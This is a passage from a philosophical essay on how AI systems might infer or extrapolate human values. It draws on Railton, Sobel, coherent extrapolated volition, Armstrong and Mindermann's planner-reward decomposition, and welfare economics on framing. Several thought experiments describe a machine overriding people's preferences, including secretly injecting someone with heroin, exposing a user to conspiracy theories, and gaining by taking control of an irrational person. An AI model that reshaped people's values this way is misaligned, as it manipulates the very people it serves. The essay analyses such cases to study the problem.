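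Zhuang makes a similar objection to Railton, using the example of David, who is miserable in a foreign city and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his flat. Zhuang asks whether a fully informed David would want him to go. If we can answer only by first knowing that music is good for David, Zhuang argues, the account is circular. If we answer from his present tastes, his good depends on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. If we answer from the tastes he would acquire, the real David may have no reason to care. Railton could reply that there is a fact about what the informed David would want, even if nobody else can tell what it is, but this assumes that "the informed David" refers to one person, or to several who agree.

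### The same facts in two orders

Suppose Fred's island has a single forest, which the islanders could keep or clear for crops. Let w be the weight Fred gives to keeping it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let him start undecided at w = 0.5. He then hears two true accounts, one of what famine is like and one of what losing the forest would be like. When he takes each one in fully, the famine account moves w halfway from its current value to 0, and the forest account moves it halfway to 1.

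| Order | Start | After the first account | After the second | Fred wants to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine, then forest | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | keep the forest |
| Forest, then famine | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | clear the forest |

Both Freds know the same facts, remember them equally well and have made no mistake in logic, yet they want opposite things. The order of the accounts matters because they change how much Fred cares. If they had changed only his estimate of how likely a famine was, the order would have made no difference, because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor and the product is the same in any order.

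More thought need not remove this dependence on order. If Fred keeps hearing the two accounts in turn, w ends up alternating between one third and two thirds, so what he wants depends on which account he heard last when the extrapolation stopped. Averaging w for the two Freds in the table gives 0.5, his value before he learned anything. Letting the two Freds debate might work better, but someone would have to set the rules of the debate.

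The rule that moves Fred halfway is invented, but people's stated preferences do depend on the order of questions in a survey. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of experiments on this and related effects. Some researchers now model order effects with operations that do not commute, so that asking A and then B leaves a person in a different state from asking B and then A. People also like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the numbers are equivalent. After a difficult choice, they tend to value what they chose more and what they rejected less, mostly when their initial preference was weak.

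These experiments mostly record unconsidered answers from short encounters. A subject who learned that the two medical descriptions were equivalent might well correct the mistake. The findings make it plausible that extrapolated values depend on order, especially where people start out torn, but they don't show that this dependence would survive a thousand years of reflection.

Sobel describes a case where an experimenter can correct for the order of experiences. To find out which ice cream somebody likes best, the experimenter cleans the taster's palate between flavours and varies the sequence, in case a trace of toothpaste has spoiled the first spoonful. The flavours do not change who the taster is, so the experimenter can treat any effect of order as a fault in the test. With larger choices, there may be no way to remove the effects of earlier experiences. In Sobel's example, an adviser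 who has already sampled many possible first kisses can't experience the next one as somebody who has never kissed anyone.

### Thought, unwanted desires and company

The other settings leave similar room. For any proposed period of thought, such as ten years, a longer one might uncover a mistake that the shorter one missed, so the choice of ten years needs a defence. Any sufficiently long period would do if the answers eventually stopped changing, but Fred's swinging opinion about the forest shows that they might not.

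Even if the amount of thought is settled, we still have to choose which moment of a person's life to consult. A person's outlook changes over a lifetime, so a fully informed Fred at twenty and a fully informed Fred at sixty may give conflicting advice. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is "unworkable", and one of his reasons is this objection, which crazy88 and the co-author call "too many voices". Picking one moment looks arbitrary, and combining them requires a way to weigh Fred's preferences at twenty against his preferences at sixty, which neither set of preferences provides.

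The question of which desires to remove is just as open. Brandt's therapy might free the woman of her dislike of dogs, but her love of the songs her grandmother sang also began as a childhood association, and it is unclear why one should go and the other stay. Brandt would keep whichever desires survive the therapy. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on his theory, objects that this process is conditioning, not reasoning. At best, it separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, whereas Brandt wanted to separate rational desires from irrational ones.

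Yudkowsky uses a different filter, the person's own wishes about what to be like, and points out that it can make the extrapolation more or less definite. Somebody who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. But somebody who is unsure what kind of person to become carries that uncertainty into thousands of later decisions.

Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment in which researchers placed artificial agents in a network of people. The agents encouraged cooperation only between selected pairs, but cooperation increased across the whole network. The experiment measured behaviour over a short time, so it does not show whether anyone's values changed. Still, the choice of company would very probably affect an extrapolation in which people grow up together.

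### Whether anyone could be fully informed

So far the trouble has been that full information allows several end points. Some critics argue that it may allow none, because nobody could be fully informed in the required sense.

Sobel starts from the claims that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to judge another fairly. The adviser would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. According to crazy88 and the co-author, Sobel raises two problems for this arrangement. Remembering a simple rural life after living a thousand others may be very different from living it, so the adviser could still misjudge it. The process might also drive the adviser mad. Requiring an adviser who stays sane may not help, because perhaps nobody who resembled Fred closely enough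 to speak for him would stay sane.

Sobel's last objection applies even if the idealization goes well. An adviser who has known a nearly perfect existence might see the real Fred as we might see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that Fred would be better off dead. That judgment would reflect the contrast between the two lives more than the quality of Fred's life.

Connie Rosati made two further objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarized in a review. Consider a man who freely points out his friends' faults. His adviser needs empathy to know what this is like for the friends, and an adviser with empathy would presumably recommend tact. But if the man has no empathy, he may not care what such an adviser wants, just as somebody who hates chocolate has no reason to order it because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would. Rosati also doubts that the idea of the adviser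 is coherent, because somebody who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate insensitivity would have to be so changeable that they had no stable character from which to prefer either one.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that the adviser is puzzling to imagine, not that such an adviser is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply to accounts on which the person knows all there is to know, and may not apply to an account that requires all the person is *capable* of knowing. Rosati also objects that these accounts identify people with their current motives and so ignore what kind of person they hope to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that those motives include personal ideals. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, limits the advice by arguing that an informed self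 can reasonably want me to want something only if it could give me reliable grounds for wanting it.

Each of these repairs may work, but each adds another choice that someone has to make. What Fred is capable of knowing depends on how many years of schooling we allow him. If his ideals conflict, someone has to decide which ones count. What an adviser could reliably convey to him depends on how long they may talk and in what language.

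The same holds for the reply that crazy88 and the co-author favour. They would simulate many versions of Fred, starting at different times and following different paths, and let some of them vote and trade in a parliament. No version has to live every life, so the problems with amnesia disappear, and voting combines the many voices. The co-authors admit that no member could compare all the possible lives and that the members might keep the prejudice against Fred's ordinary life. They also admit that if most paths lead to madness, a randomly chosen parliament would be mad too. Somebody would have to choose the paths, the members and the voting rules.

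They also argue that extrapolation can tolerate imperfections that would make a theory of value fail. Railton's account defines what a person's good *is*, so it must give a plausible answer in every case, whereas Yudkowsky's proposal only has to help a machine find out, well enough, what people value. Sobel's argument seems to require an adviser who never errs, and in *Against utilitarianism* Gwern thinks that no moral theory could meet this standard. Gwern cites two theses, in which Stephen Campbell and Anton Tupa point out that our ordinary judgements about what is better for us are also far from perfect.

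Tolerating error makes sense if there is a correct answer to come close to. A rough forecast of how Fred would feel about living in a city can be nearly right, because there is a fact about how he would feel. But the two Freds who disagree about the forest approximate the same correct answer only if something other than the extrapolation determines how much the forest matters to him.

### What the plausible procedures share

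Restricting the class removes some of the freedom. Yudkowsky observes that Fred, who has never heard of a paperclip or a solar system, would still not want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips. Almost any procedure that starts from Fred and improves his knowledge should give that result. In the forest example, hearing each account once leaves w at 0.375 or 0.625, so both Freds care about the forest and about famine, whereas a brain surgeon could have set w to 0 or 1.

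Nobody has been able to test how wide the remaining range would be for a real person. Where the plausible procedures disagree, we may not have to choose between them. A reader commenting on *Against utilitarianism* suggested that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and some recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable for that person. On this view, Fred has no determinate preference about the forest, though the islanders would still have to decide what to do with it.

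## How an assumption about mistakes amounts to an idealization

Inferring values from a real person's behaviour relies on an account of that person's mistakes. Calling a choice a mistake implies that the person would have done better to choose differently. A complete list of such corrections therefore describes an improved version of the person, as extrapolation does.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, came close to this point in an essay on what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*. In this problem, an observer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table that shows what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. The problem is easy only in that the observer has enough data and computing power, and Christiano thought it was still wide open.

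The model in this problem already predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, so engineers can't improve it in the usual way, by making its predictions more accurate. A machine that followed those predictions would do exactly what the person does, including the mistakes. To do better on the person's behalf, the machine needs an error model, which separates the behaviour to discard from the behaviour to keep. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

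A simple error model may be roughly right for driving from one place to another, but Christiano doubted that it would work for designing a city or running a company. He expected that describing how people fall short of their goals would be no easier than modelling their behaviour completely. A machine couldn't learn the description in the usual way either, because accurate prediction doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part. He thought any principled answer to what the human brain optimizes would most likely be something like reproductive success, which isn't the answer anyone wants. He thought cognitive scientists might one day do better, but would more likely conclude that the question was not well defined.

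*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a related objection to the common assumption that people choose almost optimally. The assumption is a claim about how people behave, but using it to derive a machine's goals turns it into a claim about how things ought to go.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to look for a person's "true reward function", though they doubt that there is one. A learner could explain away the biases in what the person says and does, or someone could put the person in a situation where their answers would be unbiased, for which they quote Yudkowsky's formula. They also compare eight possible goals for a machine whose user's preferences change, and put coherent extrapolated volition in the same category as methods that correct for cognitive biases. Both approaches use a single privileged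 reward function to evaluate everything, and somebody has to choose that function.

Two ways of turning an assumption about biases into an idealization condition, or the reverse, follow from the definitions Armstrong and Mindermann use. Both are derived here and are not published theorems. One imagines a better planner pursuing what the person wants, and the other selects the situations in which to trust the person.

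### Giving a person's wants to a better planner

Suppose we have a decomposition of Fred's policy, so that p(R) = π. We now choose an *ideal planner*, p*, as the standard of competence. It might be optimal choice, for example. If we keep the reward function and replace Fred's planner with the ideal one, we get a new policy:

π* = p*(R)

The policy π* is what someone with Fred's wants and none of his failings would follow. If Fred puts salt in his coffee because he mixes up the jars, p contains the mix-up and R contains his liking for sweet coffee, so he would use sugar under π*.

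The value we assume for β, which reflects how often the real driver errs, also affects what we conclude she would do if she never erred. She took the coast road on 73 of a hundred trips, which implies that she prefers it by one unit if β = 1 and by two units if β = 0.5. Suppose the coast road now gets a toll that would cost her 1.5 units. If we assumed β = 1, the ideal planner would send her to the motorway, but if we assumed β = 0.5, it would have her pay the toll.

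Watching her at the toll booth could show which of these two βs is right, but it could not rule out that β is negative and her values are the opposite.

The translation also works in the other direction. Suppose an extrapolator tells us what an improved Fred would do in every situation, and accepts p* as the standard of competence. Finding a reward function R that satisfies p*(R) = π* is then inverse reinforcement learning with a known planner, and enough different environments would remove all but the harmless ambiguities. By Theorem 1, some planner maps this R to the real Fred's behaviour. Under that planner, Fred's behaviour counts as a mistake wherever it departs from π*.

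The degenerate decompositions translate into familiar kinds of advice:

| Decomposition | What the ideal planner does with its reward | Advice to Fred |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | anything, since every policy earns 0 | no guidance |
| (p_g, R_π) | exactly what Fred does | keep every choice |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | anything except what Fred does | reverse every choice |

"Reverse every choice" is exact only when Fred has two options. If he has more, the advice rules out what he would have done but leaves open which other option to take. It also differs from giving Fred the opposite of his real values. An ideal planner with the reward −R would skilfully pursue whatever Fred most wants to avoid, whereas the anti-greedy pair only makes the planner contradict him at each step.

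In extrapolation, "keep every choice" corresponds to the procedure that leaves a person as they are, and "no guidance" corresponds to the procedure that returns zero for everybody.

We can also get any other advice we like. For any policy π′, we can pair the indifferent planner p_π with R_π′, the reward function that gives 1 for doing what π′ prescribes. The pair fits Fred, because p_π returns what he actually does whatever the reward. The ideal planner maximizes the reward, so p*(R_π′) = π′. Every policy is therefore an idealization of Fred under some decomposition that fits him perfectly. This parallels, for policies, the result that for any person and any values, some extrapolation procedure returns those values for that person.

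In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) put a version of this translation to practical use. They proposed that an action that looks wrong may be nearly optimal given the user's false beliefs about how the world responds. For example, someone steering a drone may expect it to stop as soon as they release the stick. Their method estimates such beliefs from tasks with known goals. An assistant can then infer what the user meant to do and do that instead of following their actual input. In simulations and a study with 12 participants, they found that this gave a more accurate model of what people intended.

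The method models the user as choosing competently under a false belief about the controls. Its ideal planner corrects that belief and changes nothing else. This idealization works well if knowledge of the controls is what the user lacks.

Two observers who agree about p and R can still disagree about π* if they have different ideas of the ideal planner, p*. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of the answers. The choice of p* is therefore a normative assumption in addition to the one about p.

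Under some ideals of rationality, we can't even recover a reward function. *Rational choice*, a philosophical essay, defends a standard under which somebody may rationally prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. No three numbers can represent these preferences, since apples would need a higher number than bananas, bananas a higher number than cherries, and cherries a higher number than apples. If an improved Fred still had such preferences, we could describe what he would choose from every bowl of fruit, but we couldn't use that description to assign a reward to each fruit.

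### Choosing which situations to trust

Suppose two islanders each want to keep half of the forest and clear the rest. One thinks trees and crops matter equally, while the other is unsure which matters more and is hedging. As long as they learn nothing new, they may behave identically, so the same planner and reward function can fit both. But if someone gave them a convincing argument that the forest matters more, the hedger would want to keep all of it, and the other islander might not change her mind. An observer can see this difference only if the record includes how each would respond to the argument.

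Christiano's lookup table does include this, because it covers every sequence of observations. It lists what Fred would do after reading a book, hearing a lecture or being lied to for a month. So some of the improved Freds an extrapolator imagines are already in the table, because they are the real Fred in situations he hasn't encountered.

To see what follows, add a third box, C, to Fred's choice. The diamond is still in box B. Fred's full policy is:

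- If he is told nothing, he takes A.
- If someone tells him the truth about the diamond, he takes B.
- If he hears the slogan "people like us choose C" a hundred times, he takes C.

An extrapolator who wants to know what Fred would choose "if he knew more" looks at the second line and answers B. Another, who wants Fred's spontaneous choice, free from outside influence, answers A. Someone who thinks Fred becomes most himself by absorbing his group's traditions might even answer C. Each idealization condition specifies a situation in which Fred's choice counts.

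Each condition also corresponds to an assumption about his planner. Let R_A be the reward function that gives 1 for box A and 0 for the others, and define R_B and R_C in the same way. Let p_truth be a planner that takes the box with the highest reward after hearing the truth. After silence or the slogan, it does what Fred does, whatever the reward is. Define p_silence and p_slogan similarly, each sound in its own situation and unreliable in the other two. Then:

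p_silence(R_A) = p_truth(R_B) = p_slogan(R_C) = π

All three pairs reproduce the whole policy, so we couldn't tell which is right even if we knew how Fred responds to every message. We can turn an idealization condition into a planner by assuming that Fred chooses well in the situation the condition names and unreliably elsewhere. We can turn such a planner back into a condition by finding the situation in which it is sound. An observer who trusted Fred's choices both before and after he heard the truth would have to conclude that he likes A and B equally, or that what he values depends on what he has just heard.

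It may seem obvious that we should trust the Fred who knows the truth. One simple account, that he wants the diamond and takes the box he thinks it is in, explains both A and B. We can also open the boxes to check which message is true. *Position* makes a similar point about accuracy in general. We can test accuracy against the world today, but nobody can test the output of coherent extrapolated volition this way.

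But this account already assumes that Fred wants the diamond. If he does whatever the last speaker seemed to want, his taking B is no better evidence of his values than his taking C. The slogan may also be true, since perhaps most people like Fred do choose C. In that case, allowing only true messages would not exclude it, and an extrapolator would still need a way to distinguish informing Fred from wearing him down.

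The outward form of a message isn't enough to tell us when to trust Fred's judgment afterward. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, notes that we see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone we disagree with, but usually object to brainwashing people into obedience. He asks what we should think if the conversation and the brainwashing were the same thing. People usually can't brainwash one another through pleasant conversation, so the rule "conversation is fine" has worked well enough. But if our condition let us trust Fred after any pleasant conversation, a sufficiently persuasive speaker could decide his values.

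Some writers define irrationality by what a person would do after receiving a message. *Rational choice* quotes the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa, who calls behaviour irrational if he can hope to change it "by talking to the decision maker". On this definition, someone who calls Fred's choice of A a mistake predicts that he would give it up after an explanation. The definition must limit what counts as talking, or the slogan would make his choice of B a mistake too.

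The essay strictly limits the speaker to showing a person that their own choices lead to an outcome they would have rejected at the start. In its example, you are going to a party and, considering all the possible amounts of wine, you want exactly one glass. But whenever you can choose between two amounts, you take the larger one. At the party, somebody offers you a glass and then, if you accept, a second. You will end up with none or two, neither of which you wanted. The essay concludes that your choices are irrational by your own standards, and that if you foresaw this, you would ask the host to limit you to one glass.

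This argument takes the choice you make when you can see every outcome to show what you really want. On that assumption, your preference for one glass is your goal, and accepting a second is a failure to reach it. A friend might instead think that you want the second glass and that your preference for one is the mistake, because you are too strict with yourself in advance and know what you like only with a glass in your hand. The same record of choices fits both views. The essay doesn't claim to refute every such rival, and it presents its approach to rationality as one natural option among many.

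*One-step hypothetical preferences* makes the much more cautious proposal of relying only on people's first reactions to short, unfamiliar problems, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if somebody discovered a living tribe of them. The essay calls this a minimum extrapolation and the first tentative step of coherent extrapolated volition, because the aim is to learn what people would think about a new problem without making them any smarter. The problems have to be short so that the machine reflects people's values and doesn't change them. Even then, the essay accepts that people may react differently to the same issue depending on the wording, the timing and who is asking.

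Armstrong (2019) gives a later example, about someone's attitude to a violin, in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*. Armstrong expects that a machine could ask only one or two questions before the attitude shifted and "tainted" any further answers. A commenter asked whether the original answers might be the tainted ones instead. Armstrong and the commenter could agree about everything the person would say and still disagree about which answers to believe. Asking the person to decide would not settle this, because their reply would also be a later answer.

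### Informing a person and overriding them

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use planners and reward functions to describe a machine that can change how a person behaves. They wanted to distinguish legitimate influence, such as informative advertising, from manipulation, such as misleading advertising or, at the extreme, forced brain surgery. A person's policy already covers both because it specifies what they would do in every situation, including after the surgery.

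The model has two versions of every state. In one, the machine has left the person alone, and they follow their ordinary policy. In the other, the machine has interfered, and they follow a policy that maximizes some goal the machine picked. The appendix describes two planners. The planner p_r is fully rational in both versions. The planner p_0 is fully rational when the machine leaves the person alone, but after interference it produces the imposed behaviour whatever the person values.

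*Rationality and overriding human preferences*, an essay with an earlier form of the model, describes a machine that can secretly inject somebody with heroin. The person chooses a feast if they haven't been injected and more heroin if they have. One candidate for their values is *enjoyment*, meaning pleasure that people generally endorse as genuine, which assigns 1/2 to the feast and 0 to heroin. Another is a *twisted* reward function, which equals enjoyment if the person isn't injected but counts raw pleasure if they are, assigning 1 to heroin and 1/3 to the feast.

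Someone who was fully rational and valued enjoyment would still choose the feast after the injection, so that pair does not fit. The other three do:

| Planner and reward | What the injection does | Reward if injected | Reward if left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_r, twisted | changes what the person wants, and they pursue it rationally | 1 | 1/2 |
| p_0, twisted | forces the person to take heroin, which happens to be what they now want | 1 | 1/2 |
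| p_0, enjoyment | forces the person to act against what they want | 0 | 1/2 |

A machine would inject the person if it relied on either of the first two rows, but not if it relied on the last. The essay adds that one could also model people as wanting opioids all along, with the lack of an injection overriding their rationality.

The planner p_0 is of the same kind as Fred's p_truth, since each is sound in one situation and is unaffected by the person's values in another. So the appendix already contains the translation by situations, for the case of two situations. If we accept the appendix's last pair, we trust people whom the machine has left alone, whereas if we take people to want opioids all along, we trust them only after the injection.

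Armstrong and Mindermann then define *overriding* in terms of regret. A machine overrides a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where what they do earns much less of that reward than they could have had. We can apply this definition to Fred. If the box he values is worth 1 and the other boxes 0, the regret from each message is:

| | Say nothing (he takes A) | Tell the truth (he takes B) | Repeat the slogan (he takes C) |
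|---|---|---|---|
| Fred values A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fred values B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fred values C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If Fred values B, telling him the truth helps him and repeating the slogan overrides him. If he values C, the reverse holds. Somebody therefore has to decide what Fred values before the formalism can be used to classify a message as informing or overriding him. In this example, that means deciding which situation to trust.

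The table also treats silence the same way as the slogan, since both leave Fred with a regret of 1 if he values B. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this consequence. Their model has no neutral starting point, so a machine that fails to make somebody perfectly rational also counts as overriding them. They also show that a machine may expect to gain by taking control of an irrational person, and admit that the model does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". An extrapolator who wanted Fred's choice to count because it is his own could not express this in the model.

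*Rationality and overriding human preferences* suggests a finer test, based on whether a person's behaviour would change if their values did. An incompetent person would act differently, though they might still fail to get what they wanted, whereas someone whose preferences a machine has overridden would act the same way. This test could distinguish a Fred who is merely ignorant from a Fred in the grip of a slogan. But his policy doesn't determine the result, because the test depends on what his planner would do if he had different values.

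Two stories from Carroll and colleagues show how little the formal structure helps. In the first, a machine can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which would make him a believer. In his natural state, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and the exposure at −100. As a believer, he rates being left alone at −100 and more exposure at 100. In the second, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once exercise has energized her, she rates being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she wants the trainer to keep nudging her even when she is tired and won't welcome it.

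The two stories have the same states, actions and numbers, yet many people would trust Bob before the machine influenced him and Diana after it influenced her. No rule based only on the mathematical structure can match their judgments in both cases. One could reply that a better model would include whatever makes exercise different from conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this, but think that including everything relevant would be very hard in practice.

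They also consider including the person's mental state in the state of the world, so that a single reward function can depend on it. This resembles putting messages into Fred's policy. It makes the description more complete, but someone still has to decide whether the tired or the energized Diana should judge the nudge.

### Where the translations fail

Both translations work smoothly for Fred's boxes because he has one simple want and the messages are short. Other cases cause more trouble.

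Even if we know a person's planner exactly, we may be unable to infer what they value from their behaviour. Suppose we know that a man chooses at random, so that β = 0. Under his planner, every reward function leads to the same behaviour, but the ideal planner could turn those reward functions into any policy. The same is true of the driver who turns onto the motorway from habit, if we look only at her evening drives. If we know she acts from habit, we should ignore the choice, but we still don't know which road she would prefer. An assumption about mistakes amounts to a definite idealization only if the person's wants affect their behaviour in some way.

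Information is also lost in the other direction. Suppose an extrapolator concludes that an ideal Fred would take box B, while the real Fred takes A. In the original two-box world, two of the four planners fit this description, the contrary one and the one that always takes A. A helper who only has to hand Fred a box can ignore the difference, but someone trying to correct Fred's error needs to know whether he mixed up the boxes or would have taken A regardless.

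The translation by planners has a deeper problem when idealization changes a person's ends. Replacing p with p* makes Fred better at getting what he wants without changing what he wants. This fits "knew more" when Fred lacks knowledge about means, such as where the diamond is, but it doesn't fit "were more the people we wished we were". If Fred's reward function includes his hatred of Steve, the ideal planner makes him a more competent murderer. To get Yudkowsky's result, we would have to move the hatred out of the reward function and treat it as a fault in the planner. Theorem 1 guarantees that we can, but "mistake" would then cover something Fred wholeheartedly wants, as well as slips and false beliefs.

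In the forest example, the order in which Fred heard two true accounts decided whether he wanted to keep the forest or clear it. The translation by situations can represent this, since each order is a situation and we can choose to trust Fred in one of them. But it then labels his planner in the other situation "unreliable" only because we chose not to rely on him there. The word fits even less well here, because he knew the same facts and reasoned equally well in both situations.

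Accounts such as Railton's, in which the idealized person is an adviser, add a further complication. A helper who copied the behaviour of the informed person, who already knows when the film starts, would never tell the real person to look up the time. We can fix this by asking the informed person for advice, because giving advice is also an action and the policy includes it. This requires one more assumption about the planner, that their advice is honest.

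The most serious failure concerns changes to Fred's mind that no message could produce. Christiano's table covers everything Fred could observe, including ten years of lectures, but it does not cover a Fred with more neurons or one who had thought for a thousand years, and we cannot work out what such a Fred would do from the rest of the table. Suppose two men would give the same answer to every question anyone could put to them in their lifetimes. One reasons his way to each answer and always runs out of time at the same point, while the other repeats what his grandmother taught him. If we sped up their thinking, the first might change his answers and the second might not, even though their policies are identical.

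Carroll and colleagues call a reward function *reachable* if the person has some chance of coming to hold it, given what the machine might do. They doubt that the ideal minds that philosophers describe are reachable in any meaningful sense. Roderick Firth, who proposed in 1952 to judge things by the reactions of an ideal observer, even required this observer to be omniscient.

Armstrong and Mindermann's policy already includes what a person would do after drugs or surgery, so we could add rows to the table for Fred with a faster brain, without his hatred, or with a thousand years to think. No record of the real Fred's behaviour contains these rows, so we would have to simulate his altered brain to fill them in. If we allow every physically possible alteration, the table will also have rows for the saint and the gravel collector that a surgeon could turn him into. It would then contain every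 set of values that a brain could hold, and choosing which row to trust would be the same task as choosing an extrapolation procedure.

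## How welfare economics met both problems at once

Welfare economists judge whether a policy makes people better off by looking at what people choose. This worked as long as they could assume that people choose consistently, but behavioural economists have since shown that many choices depend on how the options are presented. Welfare economists who still want to learn from choices therefore have to decide which ones to trust. For that they need an account of people's errors, as in reward inference, and of how the same people would choose without them, as in extrapolation.

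### When choices change with the frame

The traditional method, *revealed preference*, infers what people prefer from what they choose. In a 2016 paper, the economist Douglas Bernheim lists its premises: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, stable and coherent preferences govern our judgements, and we seek to benefit ourselves when we choose. If these hold, an economist can tell whether Norma is better off with a salad or a sandwich by finding out which she would choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that inverse reinforcement learning makes similar assumptions, with a reward function representing the preferences.

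An experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler shows the difficulty. They gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it. They asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Everyone could go home with either a mug or the money, yet the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, agree that this difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. They also describe a study of workers who chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, whatever the time of delivery.

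A *frame* is a feature of the choice, such as the wording or the time of day, that affects what people choose but seems to have no bearing on their interests. When people choose differently under different frames, we can sometimes tell which choice is the mistake. A household that pays more than it needs to for the same electricity has made a mistake, because we can rank tariffs by price without knowing anyone's tastes. We have no similar way to rank a mug against money, or an apple against a Mars bar.

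In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Cass Sunstein nevertheless want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Thaler and Sunstein thus define error using idealization conditions much like Yudkowsky's "knew more, thought faster".

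### Ranking options without explaining the choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to define what is better for a person directly from the pattern of their choices, without first explaining those choices. They accept that the resulting ranking may be incomplete.

They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may affect behaviour but that the economist treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation. The economist then selects the *welfare-relevant domain*, G, which contains the situations from which to take guidance. The ranking, written P*, follows from these:

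x P* y if and only if, in every situation (X, d) in G that offers both x and y, y is not in C(X, d)

Under P*, x ranks above y only if the person never chooses y when they could have x. Suppose a student values the mug at $3.12 in one frame and $7.12 in another. P* then ranks the mug above any sum under $3.12 and below any sum over $7.12, but doesn't rank it against the sums in between.

P* has no cycles, however erratic the person's choices are. Suppose it ranked x above y, y above z, and z above x, and that G includes a situation offering all three. The person could not choose any of them, because an option ranked above it would always be available. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that people always choose something. P* also never contradicts a choice made within G, since it ranks nothing on offer above what the person chose. Any ranking that put x above y where P* did not would contradict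 a choice, because in some situation in G the person chose y although x was available.

The economist also has to decide which features belong to the options and which to the ancillary condition. If every detail belonged to the options, a mug chosen on Monday and a mug chosen on Tuesday would be different options, so no two choices could conflict, but no choice could be a guide to any other. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else chose on the person's behalf. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. The time of the person's own choice does not carry over to a choice made by somebody else, so they treat it as an ancillary condition. They accept that other economists may classify features differently.

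### What excluding a frame does

Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. To see how P* treats him, suppose that the cafeteria also sells stale rolls, and that the manager can put either the cake shelf or the fruit shelf at eye level. Joe chooses as follows:

| On offer | Cake shelf at eye level | Fruit shelf at eye level |
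|---|---|---|
| cake, apple | cake | apple |
| cake, roll | cake | cake |
| apple, roll | apple | apple |
| cake, apple, roll | cake | apple |

If both frames are in the welfare-relevant domain, the cake and the apple each rank above the roll. Neither ranks above the other, because Joe sometimes takes the apple when he could have cake and sometimes does the reverse. If we exclude the frame with fruit at eye level, Joe never takes the apple when cake is available, so the ranking is complete, with cake first, the apple second and the roll third. If we exclude the frame with cake at eye level instead, the ranking is also complete, but the apple comes first.

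Joe's choices are the same whichever frame is excluded, and the table gives no reason to exclude one rather than the other. Whoever excludes a frame therefore decides whether cake or an apple is better for Joe.

Excluding some of Joe's choices could not put the roll first, because he rejects it in both frames. We seem to learn more from his choices here than we could under Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, in which behaviour rules out no reward function. The difference comes from one premise that Bernheim and Rangel keep from the traditional method, that a choice within the domain counts in favour of the chosen option. This premise rules out the contrary planner, under which Joe would want the roll most.

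### Reasons for excluding a frame

Bernheim and Rangel look for reasons to exclude a frame without already knowing the person's preferences. Their main reason is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Suppose somebody chooses x after hearing two options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, the person may not have been able to read the written part, so we have a reason to trust the choice of x. Another of their examples is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right.

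In 2016, Bernheim turned this into a definition. A choice is a mistake if the person misjudged the options or their consequences, given the information they had, and would otherwise have chosen another available option. He wanted to avoid the circularity of defining mistakes as departures from true preferences while inferring true preferences from choices that were not mistakes, as economists had often done. In his main example, which is close to Fred's, Norma can take a red box of apples or a yellow box of pears. She takes the yellow one because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas. Her choice is a mistake if she would take the red box after looking inside both.

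Other ways of choosing between frames work less well. We could ask Joe which of his choices should count, but his answer would be one more choice, and adding a situation to the domain can never add a ranking to P* and may remove one. His answer would settle the conflict only if we gave it priority over his other choices. If we asked him to justify that priority, his new answer would need the same justification, and so on without end. Bernheim and Rangel also consider following the choice the person makes in most frames, but an economist can create any number of frames by varying trivial details, and the person may understand the options best in a rare frame.

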